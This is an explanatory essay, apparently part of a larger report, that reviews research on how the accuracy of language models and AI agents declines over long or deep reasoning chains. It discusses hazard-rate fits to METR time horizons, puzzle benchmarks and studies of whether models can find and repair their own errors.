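On many repetitive tasks, accuracy stays close to 100% for a while and then drops, whereas a constant error rate would make it fall from the first steps. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared as *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and three other leading models. The tasks included replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (small matrices used in quantum mechanics) while keeping track of an overall phase. The drop usually came between 10 and 100 symbols, far too early for the models to have run out of context.

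Hou and colleagues fit the chance that all $N$ symbols are correct with

$$P(N) = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1})$$

where $\beta_0$ is the basic error rate and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rate grows with length. If $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary exponential decay. They attribute larger values to interference between tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context. In the letter task no answer depends on any other, so an early mistake cannot spoil later ones by giving them a false premise.

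Their explanation is plausible, but the fit alone does not establish it. The formula uses a single error rate for each string length, so it does not distinguish an error rate that rises towards the end of a string from one that is higher throughout long strings.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. They tested three reasoning models on eight tasks, including list reversal and arithmetic, with about 200,000 prompts in total. In their model, small errors in attention add up over the context, and the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the task's length $c$, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the output can go wrong. If $q = 2$, their formula reduces to

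$$P(c) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r c^2}\right)$$

The table compares the formulas, each adjusted to give 50% at the same length. For Hou and colleagues' formula, it uses a horizon of 50 symbols and $\alpha = 1.05$, a value within the range they found.

| Formula | Half the 50% horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant error rate | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
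| Hou and colleagues | 90% | 1 in 8 million | practically 0 |
| Raju and Netrapalli | 94% | 16% | 0.7% |

The two newer formulas nearly agree for chains shorter than the horizon but disagree completely for longer ones. Both predict a higher success rate for short chains than $p^n$ does. The argument about filtered facts concerns chains well beyond the horizon, where it is hard to tell from the experiments which formula is right. Raju and Netrapalli usually took 200 samples at each length, so at a true success rate of 0.7% they would expect only one or two successes.

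### The same steps in a longer task

A more direct test is to give a model the same steps twice, once as a complete task and once as the beginning of a longer one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, did this with a task adapted from Raju and Netrapalli. The model starts with a number $x_0$ and repeatedly multiplies by one listed coefficient and adds another:

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

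Zhao generated 100 problems of 48 steps and cut each short to make a 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one. In a second experiment, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24, given none earlier, was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task was extended to 96 steps.

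Unlike self-conditioning, this lowers the chance of an error-free chain. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Per-step accuracy measured on short derivations may therefore overestimate accuracy on long ones, particularly if those start from more material.

The same finding suggests that splitting long chains into separate tasks could make them more reliable. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Hou and colleagues also recommend splitting long tasks. With the values used in the table above, their formula gives a string of 100 symbols a one-in-eight-million chance of being entirely correct. Splitting the string into four separate prompts of 25 symbols raises that chance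 to 66%, if the splitting itself causes no errors. If accuracy drops this sharply in scientific derivations, dividing the work into parts, where possible, can avoid much of the drop.

Whether the error rate stays constant along a derivation depends on how far back its steps refer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured errors separately for each part of a 400-step bookkeeping task. For each record, Qwen3-8B (without thinking) had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs the counter was never wrong. Errors in handling the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. But the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

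Most of this rise comes from longer gaps between repeats and the growing number of codes the model has seen. Codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could come up again only late in the task, and the model also began to report new codes as repeats once it had seen many. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed repeats no more often late in the task than early on. A derivation in which each line uses only the previous one might therefore keep a fairly steady error rate, while one that keeps returning to old results gets harder as it grows.

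Even the counter failed in every run when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. In another experiment, Serval made one of the model's earlier counts 10 too high, and all 20 runs carried the error forward.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested AI agents (models that use software tools in a loop) on more realistic tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

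The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025): a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, a term from the statistics of how long things last, is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, as in radioactive decay, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord suggested that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, each of which the agent has to get right, which is the $p^n$ argument with minutes in place of steps.

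The exponential curve implied by a constant hazard fitted the data decently. It did about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter per model instead of two. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of only 0.4% (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip). Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also noted that METR's curve combines people of different ability, which could produce this result even if each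 person had a constant hazard.

### The shape parameter

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^k\right)$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of succeeding at a task of length $t$. The scale $\lambda$ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so the shape parameter $k$ determines how it changes with time. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$ and rises when $k > 1$. It falls by about 24% with each doubling of time when $k = 0.6$, and by about 35% when $k = 0.37$.

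Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger $\lambda$, but $k$ showed no clear trend. Hamilton took this to mean that scaling had lowered the overall failure rate without giving models the human tendency to become much less likely to fail once a task is under way.

This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

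We can write the curve in terms of the 50% horizon $T$ as $S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$. At ten times the horizon, a constant hazard gives a $2^{-10}$ chance of success, or about 0.1%. With $k = 0.6$, the exponent is $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, and the chance of success is 6%. The last row of the table shows the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, set to match the $k = 0.6$ curve at 50% and 80% success.

| Curve | One tenth of the horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times | A hundred times |
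| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k = 1$ | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| $k = 0.6$ | 84% | 35% | 6% | 0.002% |
| $k = 0.37$ | 74% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Log-logistic | 84% | 38% | 16% | 3% |

If success fell with derivation length as it does with task length, a model with $k = 0.6$ would be about 60 times more likely to reach a fact at ten times its 50% horizon than $p^n$ implies. It would also be less reliable on short tasks. Its 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with about a seventieth if $k = 1$.

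But the choice of curve matters as much as the value of $k$. At a hundred times the horizon, the success rate in the table's log-logistic row is about 2,000 times that in the $k = 0.6$ Weibull row. The data hardly distinguish the two curves. Of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared, the Weibull curve fit seven better and the log-logistic the other seven. When METR (2026) tested curves on tasks left out of the fit, the two again did about equally well. METR's data also can't be used to check such long-range predictions for the best models, because as of March 2026 its longest task took under 30 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

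### Whether the hazard falls within a task

All of this assumes that a task's length in human time measures progress along a chain, which is doubtful. A time horizon measures human labour, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the length of time an AI can work independently. A model might do in one step what takes a person an hour, or the reverse. Human times are also noisy. METR found that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of its best estimate of a task's true length. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks but measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Such noise flattens the success curve and so lowers the fitted $k$.

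Hamilton acknowledged a related problem, that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data. No agent attempts the same task at two lengths, so the six-hour tasks may be harder or easier per hour than the one-hour tasks.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the overall hazard fall over time, even when it doesn't fall within any single task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. In the first hour, it fails on 30% of all tasks. By the sixth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, so it fails on about 12% of the surviving attempts.

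Zhao proves that this problem is general. If tasks may differ in difficulty, a fitted Weibull $k$ below 1 is compatible with any true $k$ at or above the fitted value, including values that give a rising hazard. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted $k$ was 0.53 because the tasks varied in difficulty. Ord's argument that every model has $k$ below 1 is therefore weaker than it seems, since all the models attempted much the same mixed set of tasks.

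Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding at it twice is as unlikely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task of twice the length. For a hazard with shape $k$, the equivalent length is $2^{1/k}$ times as great, or about 3.2 times if $k = 0.6$. Zhao used this relationship to estimate $k$ from METR's repeated runs and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, $k$ was significantly above 1, which would mean a rising hazard. In the enlarged suite, $k$ was significantly above 1 for only three of the five strongest models that Zhao could analyse in the same way. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the estimates still tended to be above 1, but not significantly so for any of the ten strongest models. Zhao also cites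 an anonymous paper that independently reached a similar conclusion.

Even these estimates assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments with 24 and 48 steps show that this kind of assumption can fail. If the early steps of longer tasks are harder, the estimate of $k$ is too high. METR's data therefore do not establish whether the hazard falls or rises within a task.

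For a filtered fact, it matters a lot whether the slow decline comes from a falling hazard or from a mixture. Suppose a model succeeds at 6% of attempts at tasks ten times its horizon. If its chance of success is 6% on every such task, 50 independent attempts at any one of them would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. If instead it nearly always succeeds at 6% of the tasks and nearly always fails at the rest, more attempts at a task it fails would hardly help. METR's data look closer to the second case. In an analysis cited by Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. The average success rate on long tasks is therefore a poor guide to a model's chance of completing a particular derivation.

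## Why accuracy falls as problems get deeper

When a model attempts one of METR's tasks several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time, which suggests that a task's difficulty doesn't depend only on its length. It may also depend on whether the derivation is a single chain, in which each step needs the result of the one before, or several short chains that meet at the end.

A computation graph shows this shape, with each result as a node and arrows to it from the results it depends on. The table gives the graph for 7 × 49, worked out digit by digit.

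| Step | Computation | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 | the question |
| 2 | Write down the 3 | step 1 |
| 3 | Carry the 6 | step 1 |
| 4 | 7 × 4 = 28 | the question |
| 5 | 28 + 6 = 34 | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Join 34 and 3 to get 343 | steps 2 and 5 |

A problem's length is its total number of steps, here six. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest dependent chain, here four (steps 1, 3, 5 and 6). Its breadth is the maximum number of results the solver has to hold at once, when the steps are done in the order that keeps this number smallest. Here the breadth is three, because the solver must have the 3, the 6 and the 28 available just before the addition.

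Derivation distance measures length because it counts every inference. The formula $p^n$ also depends only on length, so six steps with $p = 0.99$ all succeed 94% of the time, whether they form one chain or three. But depth and breadth can affect $p$ itself. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) treats a written solution as an ordering of the steps in a graph, with each step placed after the steps it needs. In a broad graph, some lines have to use results from much earlier in the text, and Serval's bookkeeping experiment suggests that this is harder for models than using the previous line.

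### Faith and Fate

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented three kinds of problem as computation graphs: multiplying numbers with up to five digits, solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are adjacent in the list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

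Training on the task didn't prevent this drop in accuracy. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same result.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of computation they had seen in training and had not learned a general method. For each result in a test problem, they counted how often the full computation leading up to it had appeared in training. The counts were much higher for problems the model got right. This is only a correlation, and problems with small digits or zeros might be easier and also involve computations that appear more often in training. Stronger evidence is that 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications came with working that contained at least one error, so the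 model probably didn't get those answers from its working.

If current models could only reassemble familiar pieces of working, the case for filtering would be stronger, because they could not derive a fact by an unfamiliar route, even a short one.

The paper also gives a theoretical limit on accuracy when a model applies the same operation repeatedly. Let $e$ be the chance that a step turns a correct state into a wrong one, and let $c$ be the largest chance that a step turns a wrong state back into a correct one. The chance $s_n$ that the state is correct after $n$ steps then satisfies

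$$s_n \le (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

As $n$ grows, this limit falls exponentially towards $c/(c+e)$. Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is much smaller than $e$, because a correct operation on a wrong number gives the right answer only by luck. With $e$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.1%, the limit falls to about 9%. But a model that rereads its work could have a much larger $c$. With $c$ at 10% and $e$ still at 1%, the limit falls only to about 91%. The result depends on errors going unrepaired, so it doesn't show that long derivations must fail.

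Models have become much better at multiplication since 2023. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working. Larger numbers still require working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly on multiplication and division. Reasoning helped, but a single calculation took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens.

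Raju and Netrapalli reran the multiplication and list tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy still fell with length, but the decline followed their formula for accumulated noise, even when the prompt spelled out the method for the list task. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit's place with a term such as $x^3$, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This is good evidence that many of the errors came from mixing up similar digits, since labels would not give a model a general ability to combine steps.

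### Inference inside one forward pass

A language model produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Consider a multi-hop question, such as which river flows through the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born. It takes three hops: Poland, Warsaw, the Vistula. To answer immediately, the model has to find Poland early enough in the stack to leave enough layers for the other two hops. If it can write "Poland" first, the next pass starts from that result with the whole stack available.

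Depth is the main difficulty within a pass, since a layer can do many computations side by side. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) shows this with a purpose-built model that applies the same layers as many times as the experimenters choose. The task was to determine whether one point in a network was reachable from another. For a four-hop question, the model needed four repetitions, and with three it did no better than chance. This follows from the design, which lets each repetition carry information across only one link. On nested true-or-false expressions, accuracy fell gradually instead, so the one-hop-per-repetition pattern doesn't hold for every task.

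A small ordinary model can run into a similar limit. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that wrote out the partial products of a multiplication and then had to sum as many as nine of them in a single step. It got the single-digit products right but scored 0% on the final answers. For 983 × 43, it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

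Much larger models have a higher limit. *Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication without writing out steps. Four-digit multiplication is near the limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better at it when given meaningless filler tokens to process before answering. Filler contains no intermediate results, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why writing out the steps helps. It argues that the memory needed to multiply grows with the square of the number of digits if the model answers directly, but stays almost constant if it writes out the steps.

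A model that does several inferences in one pass writes a shorter chain. If a derivation has 60 small inferences and the model can do three at a time, it writes only 20 steps. At an accuracy of 0.99 per written step, this raises the chance of an error-free derivation from 55% to 82%. But if the larger steps are only 0.97 accurate, the gain disappears. A textbook's step count may therefore overstate how many chances a model has to make an error, by an amount that depends on which inferences the model can combine reliably.

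Multi-hop questions can be hard even with written reasoning. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, use "single-pass" to mean one call to the model, including everything it writes. They propose that a question with $h$ hops and a text of length $L$ makes a demand of

$$\beta = \beta_0 + \alpha L \gamma^{h-1}$$

where $\beta_0$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. When the demand exceeds what the model's output can carry, accuracy should drop sharply. They report that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B followed the predicted curves, and that accuracy improved when they asked for one hop per call and rewrote the question after each answer.

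The theorem behind the curves supports them less than it appears to. It defines demand as the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text, so if the text settles the answer, demand is zero and the theorem sets no limit. The exponential growth with hops is a separate assumption, so the agreement with the data supports the formula but not the theorem.

### The Illusion of Thinking

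The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail on deep problems comes from puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

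Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle they tested. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

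Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures mostly came from how the experiments were designed. Some models identified the pattern but stopped listing moves to keep the answer short. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models were marked wrong for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials and conceded that most models' accuracy collapsed well before they would have run out of tokens.

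In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also reported that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A wrong move that early can't be a decision to abbreviate, so output limits don't explain the main result. (They would hardly matter for a derivation of a few hundred lines either, which fits easily within them.)

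The models may have failed either to reason or to execute the solution. The programs show that they knew a method for the Tower of Hanoi, though they could have memorised such a famous program. Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit rule for each move and shuffled the disk labels so that remembered solutions would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before and again fitted their noise formula, which suggests that the models failed in execution.

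However, early steps seem to be less reliable when they belong to a longer task, as in Zhao's experiments. If the first error typically comes around move 40, a constant error rate would let a model finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

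Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to remove the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. They attribute this partly to limits in the model's reasoning, but 255 moves still have to be correct, and an error rate of 1% per move would allow that only 8% of the time. (*Finding and repairing errors* covers systems that split a problem further and vote on each step.)

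The results on River Crossing were very different, and length was a poor measure of difficulty. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. They take far fewer moves, but there are also far fewer ways to solve them.

Later models get further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, and Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or long plans. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, where the same pattern repeats at every size, and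 failed earlier on puzzles with many interacting constraints or many possible moves.

### Chains with the method supplied

Puzzles change in several ways at once as they grow. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed the need to find a method by giving models an explicit list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps. Each step combines two earlier values:

$$S_t = S_i \;\text{(operation)}\; S_j$$

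The experimenters varied how far back the earlier values could be, from one step to seven. They tested 15 models on 55,000 problems. The models included gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, but no commercial frontier models.

The average share of correct final answers fell from 63% on 5-step problems to 20% on 95-step problems. For the ten models that usually showed their steps, the correct prefix (the share of steps before the first error) fell from 88.8% to 28.4%.

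A constant error rate per step would produce roughly the same fall in the correct prefix, so the fall alone doesn't show that later steps are harder. The average error-free stretch grew from about 4.4 steps to about 27. An error rate of 3.9% per step would give a correct prefix of 88.8% in a 5-step procedure and 25% in a 95-step one, slightly worse than the models did. The average covers different models and operations, though, so it could hide a rising error rate in some of them.

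Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error, but state-tracking errors, such as using the wrong value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer. The correct prefix also fell from 46.3% when steps used only the most recent values to 37.2% when they could use values from up to four steps back, with no further drop at seven.

Among wrong answers to 95-step procedures, 43.1% contained no readable final answer. Some of the arithmetic mistakes were only rounding differences. When the experimenters accepted values within 1% instead of 0.1%, the correct prefix of one model, Magistral-Small, rose from 51.7% to 85.1%.

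In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied depth separately from what they call working memory. To vary depth, they used chains of 1 to 12 operations, each acting on the previous result. They tested Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, all weaker than the best models of 2026. Most of the seven solved every chain of up to four steps, and none solved any 12-step chain. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell from 100% at four steps to 0% at five.

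Accumulated errors can't cause a drop like that, because a model that always gets four steps right should get most five-step problems right too. The longer chains can involve larger numbers, which may partly explain the drop. The data also look less reliable than the paper suggests, because it states that each level had 50 problems but reports scores such as 17% and 67%, which are impossible with that number.

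To test working memory, Patil and colleagues had seven models add up between 2 and 200 products of single digits. All seven were perfect with 12 products and scored zero with 30, which Patil and colleagues call an architectural limit that larger models can't overcome. But a model can add each product to a running total, which requires holding only two numbers at once, so the breadth of the problem is two. The models may have failed because they didn't work in that order, or because they wrote too little down. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a running total over more than 2,000 numbers.

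Stronger models still lose accuracy on deeper problems. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 read facts and rules in a logic programming language and answered questions with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. All the models were nearly perfect at shallow depths. The accuracy of most dropped sharply after depth 10, and several fell to nearly 50%. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16. Deeper problems usually also have more steps, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth.

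*GraphNIAH* (2026) varied depth and size separately, using questions about real-world networks. Every model was less accurate on deeper questions. When the connected part of the network grew from size 100 to size 250, accuracy also fell from 69–88% to 43–67% for GPT-5.6 Sol and three Gemini models. On one kind of question, size had a large effect but depth had no consistent one. In a scientific derivation, finding the relevant facts among everything a model knows could similarly matter more than the number of steps that follow.

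### Slips, lost state and missing methods

These experiments mix at least three causes of failure, and each protects a filtered fact differently. One is accumulated slips, where the model has a method and keeps track of its place but occasionally makes a mistake. The argument from error compounding fits this cause best, since a longer derivation gives more chances to slip. Models can avoid many slips by writing a program to do the calculation, as they did for the Tower of Hanoi.

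Losing track of state is a different kind of error because each operation can be valid in itself while the model is wrong about the situation it applies to. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127. Keeping a written record helps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) suggests that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at restacking blocks because its written reasoning serves as working memory. The risk of losing track depends on how far back a derivation refers, as well as on its length.

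When a model hasn't learned the method a problem requires, the length of the solution hardly matters. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. Their best model, T5-small, solved 81% of block-stacking puzzles of sizes 8 to 10, which were larger than any in training. But it failed every Tower of Hanoi test with two or more disks, even though the two-disk puzzle takes only three moves. Similarly, a model that can do 300 lines of routine algebra could fail at a three-line derivation that depends on an unfamiliar trick.

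This protection can disappear abruptly once a model learns the trick, and sometimes the model has already learned it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplications, only a minority of which (10% or 25% in some runs) included the working. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was close to zero when the experimenters took the model's most likely output, but when they sampled outputs at random, the share of correct answers in some runs was about the same as the share of training examples with working. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%. A developer who had checked only the most likely output before that step would have concluded that the model couldn't multiply.

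## Finding and repairing errors

A model that repairs its errors does not need an error-free chain, but it must be able to notice an error, locate it, and correct it. The small transformer that multiplied 983 by 43 and got 43,992 could have noticed its error from the last digit, which should be 9 because 3 × 3 = 9. But the last digit doesn't show that the error was in adding the partial products. Even after locating the error, the model would still have to do the addition correctly, which it failed to do the first time.

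Models can be able to detect errors without being able to correct them, or the reverse. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small open models failed mainly at noticing errors as they wrote, but even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared detecting wrong answers with producing better ones, and found that which ability limits performance depends on the task and the model.

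### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Rewording the request for a review sometimes reduced the decline but never raised accuracy.

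Earlier studies had reported gains, but their experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the reviews as soon as the model was right. This helps a lot, because it prevents the model from abandoning a right answer and shows when to try another. With this help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, but guessing would have done almost as well. When the first answer was wrong, two guesses among the remaining four options would find the right one half the time, bringing accuracy to about 88%.

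Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Having copies of the model criticise each other did not help much either. A debate using nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

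For these models, then, the premise that nothing repairs an error was close to true, and a review could make a derivation worse.

### Reasoning models and inserted errors

Reasoning models are much better at locating errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave models chains of reasoning from an existing test and asked them to find the first wrong step. The table shows how often two OpenAI models found it.

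| Task | GPT-4 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 44% | 91% |
| Matching brackets | 17% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 64% |

They then tested recovery in nine open reasoning models. They cut off correct chains of thought at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through and inserted something harmful or irrelevant, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer in most of their eight attempts, and larger models recovered more reliably. Short expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help, since paraphrasing the chain removed many of them and lowered accuracy. Recovering from some insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

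But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. A model can recover from an error in such a problem by starting over, but starting over helps much less in a derivation near the limit of its ability.

The studies disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. Von Recum and colleagues found that early insertions did more harm than late ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) argues that late errors do more harm, because a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and has less chance to correct them. In its own data, however, numerical errors in short school problems reduced accuracy by about 60% whether they came at step 2, 3 or 4.

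Models without reasoning training often have the knowledge to fix an error but don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the model's success rate drops when the error appears to be its own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. At that average, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would reach it only 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

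Tsui found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message, and called this a blind spot. Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69% on errors in GSM8K solutions. Reasoning models had a small one or none, and a model of the same size as Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on its own errors than on the user's. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, because most collections of example answers contain almost no corrections, whereas collections of reasoning examples contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

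An error in a model's written reasoning doesn't always make its final answer wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning never corrected the error and reached a wrong conclusion. The smaller Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error explicitly in its reasoning. Counting errors in a written derivation may therefore overstate how often the final result is wrong.

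### Reasoning models and their own errors

Inserted errors are probably easier to repair than natural ones. An inserted error is usually something the model would not have written, so the model can recognize it as wrong. A natural error may come from a confusion that the model still has when it rereads the line.

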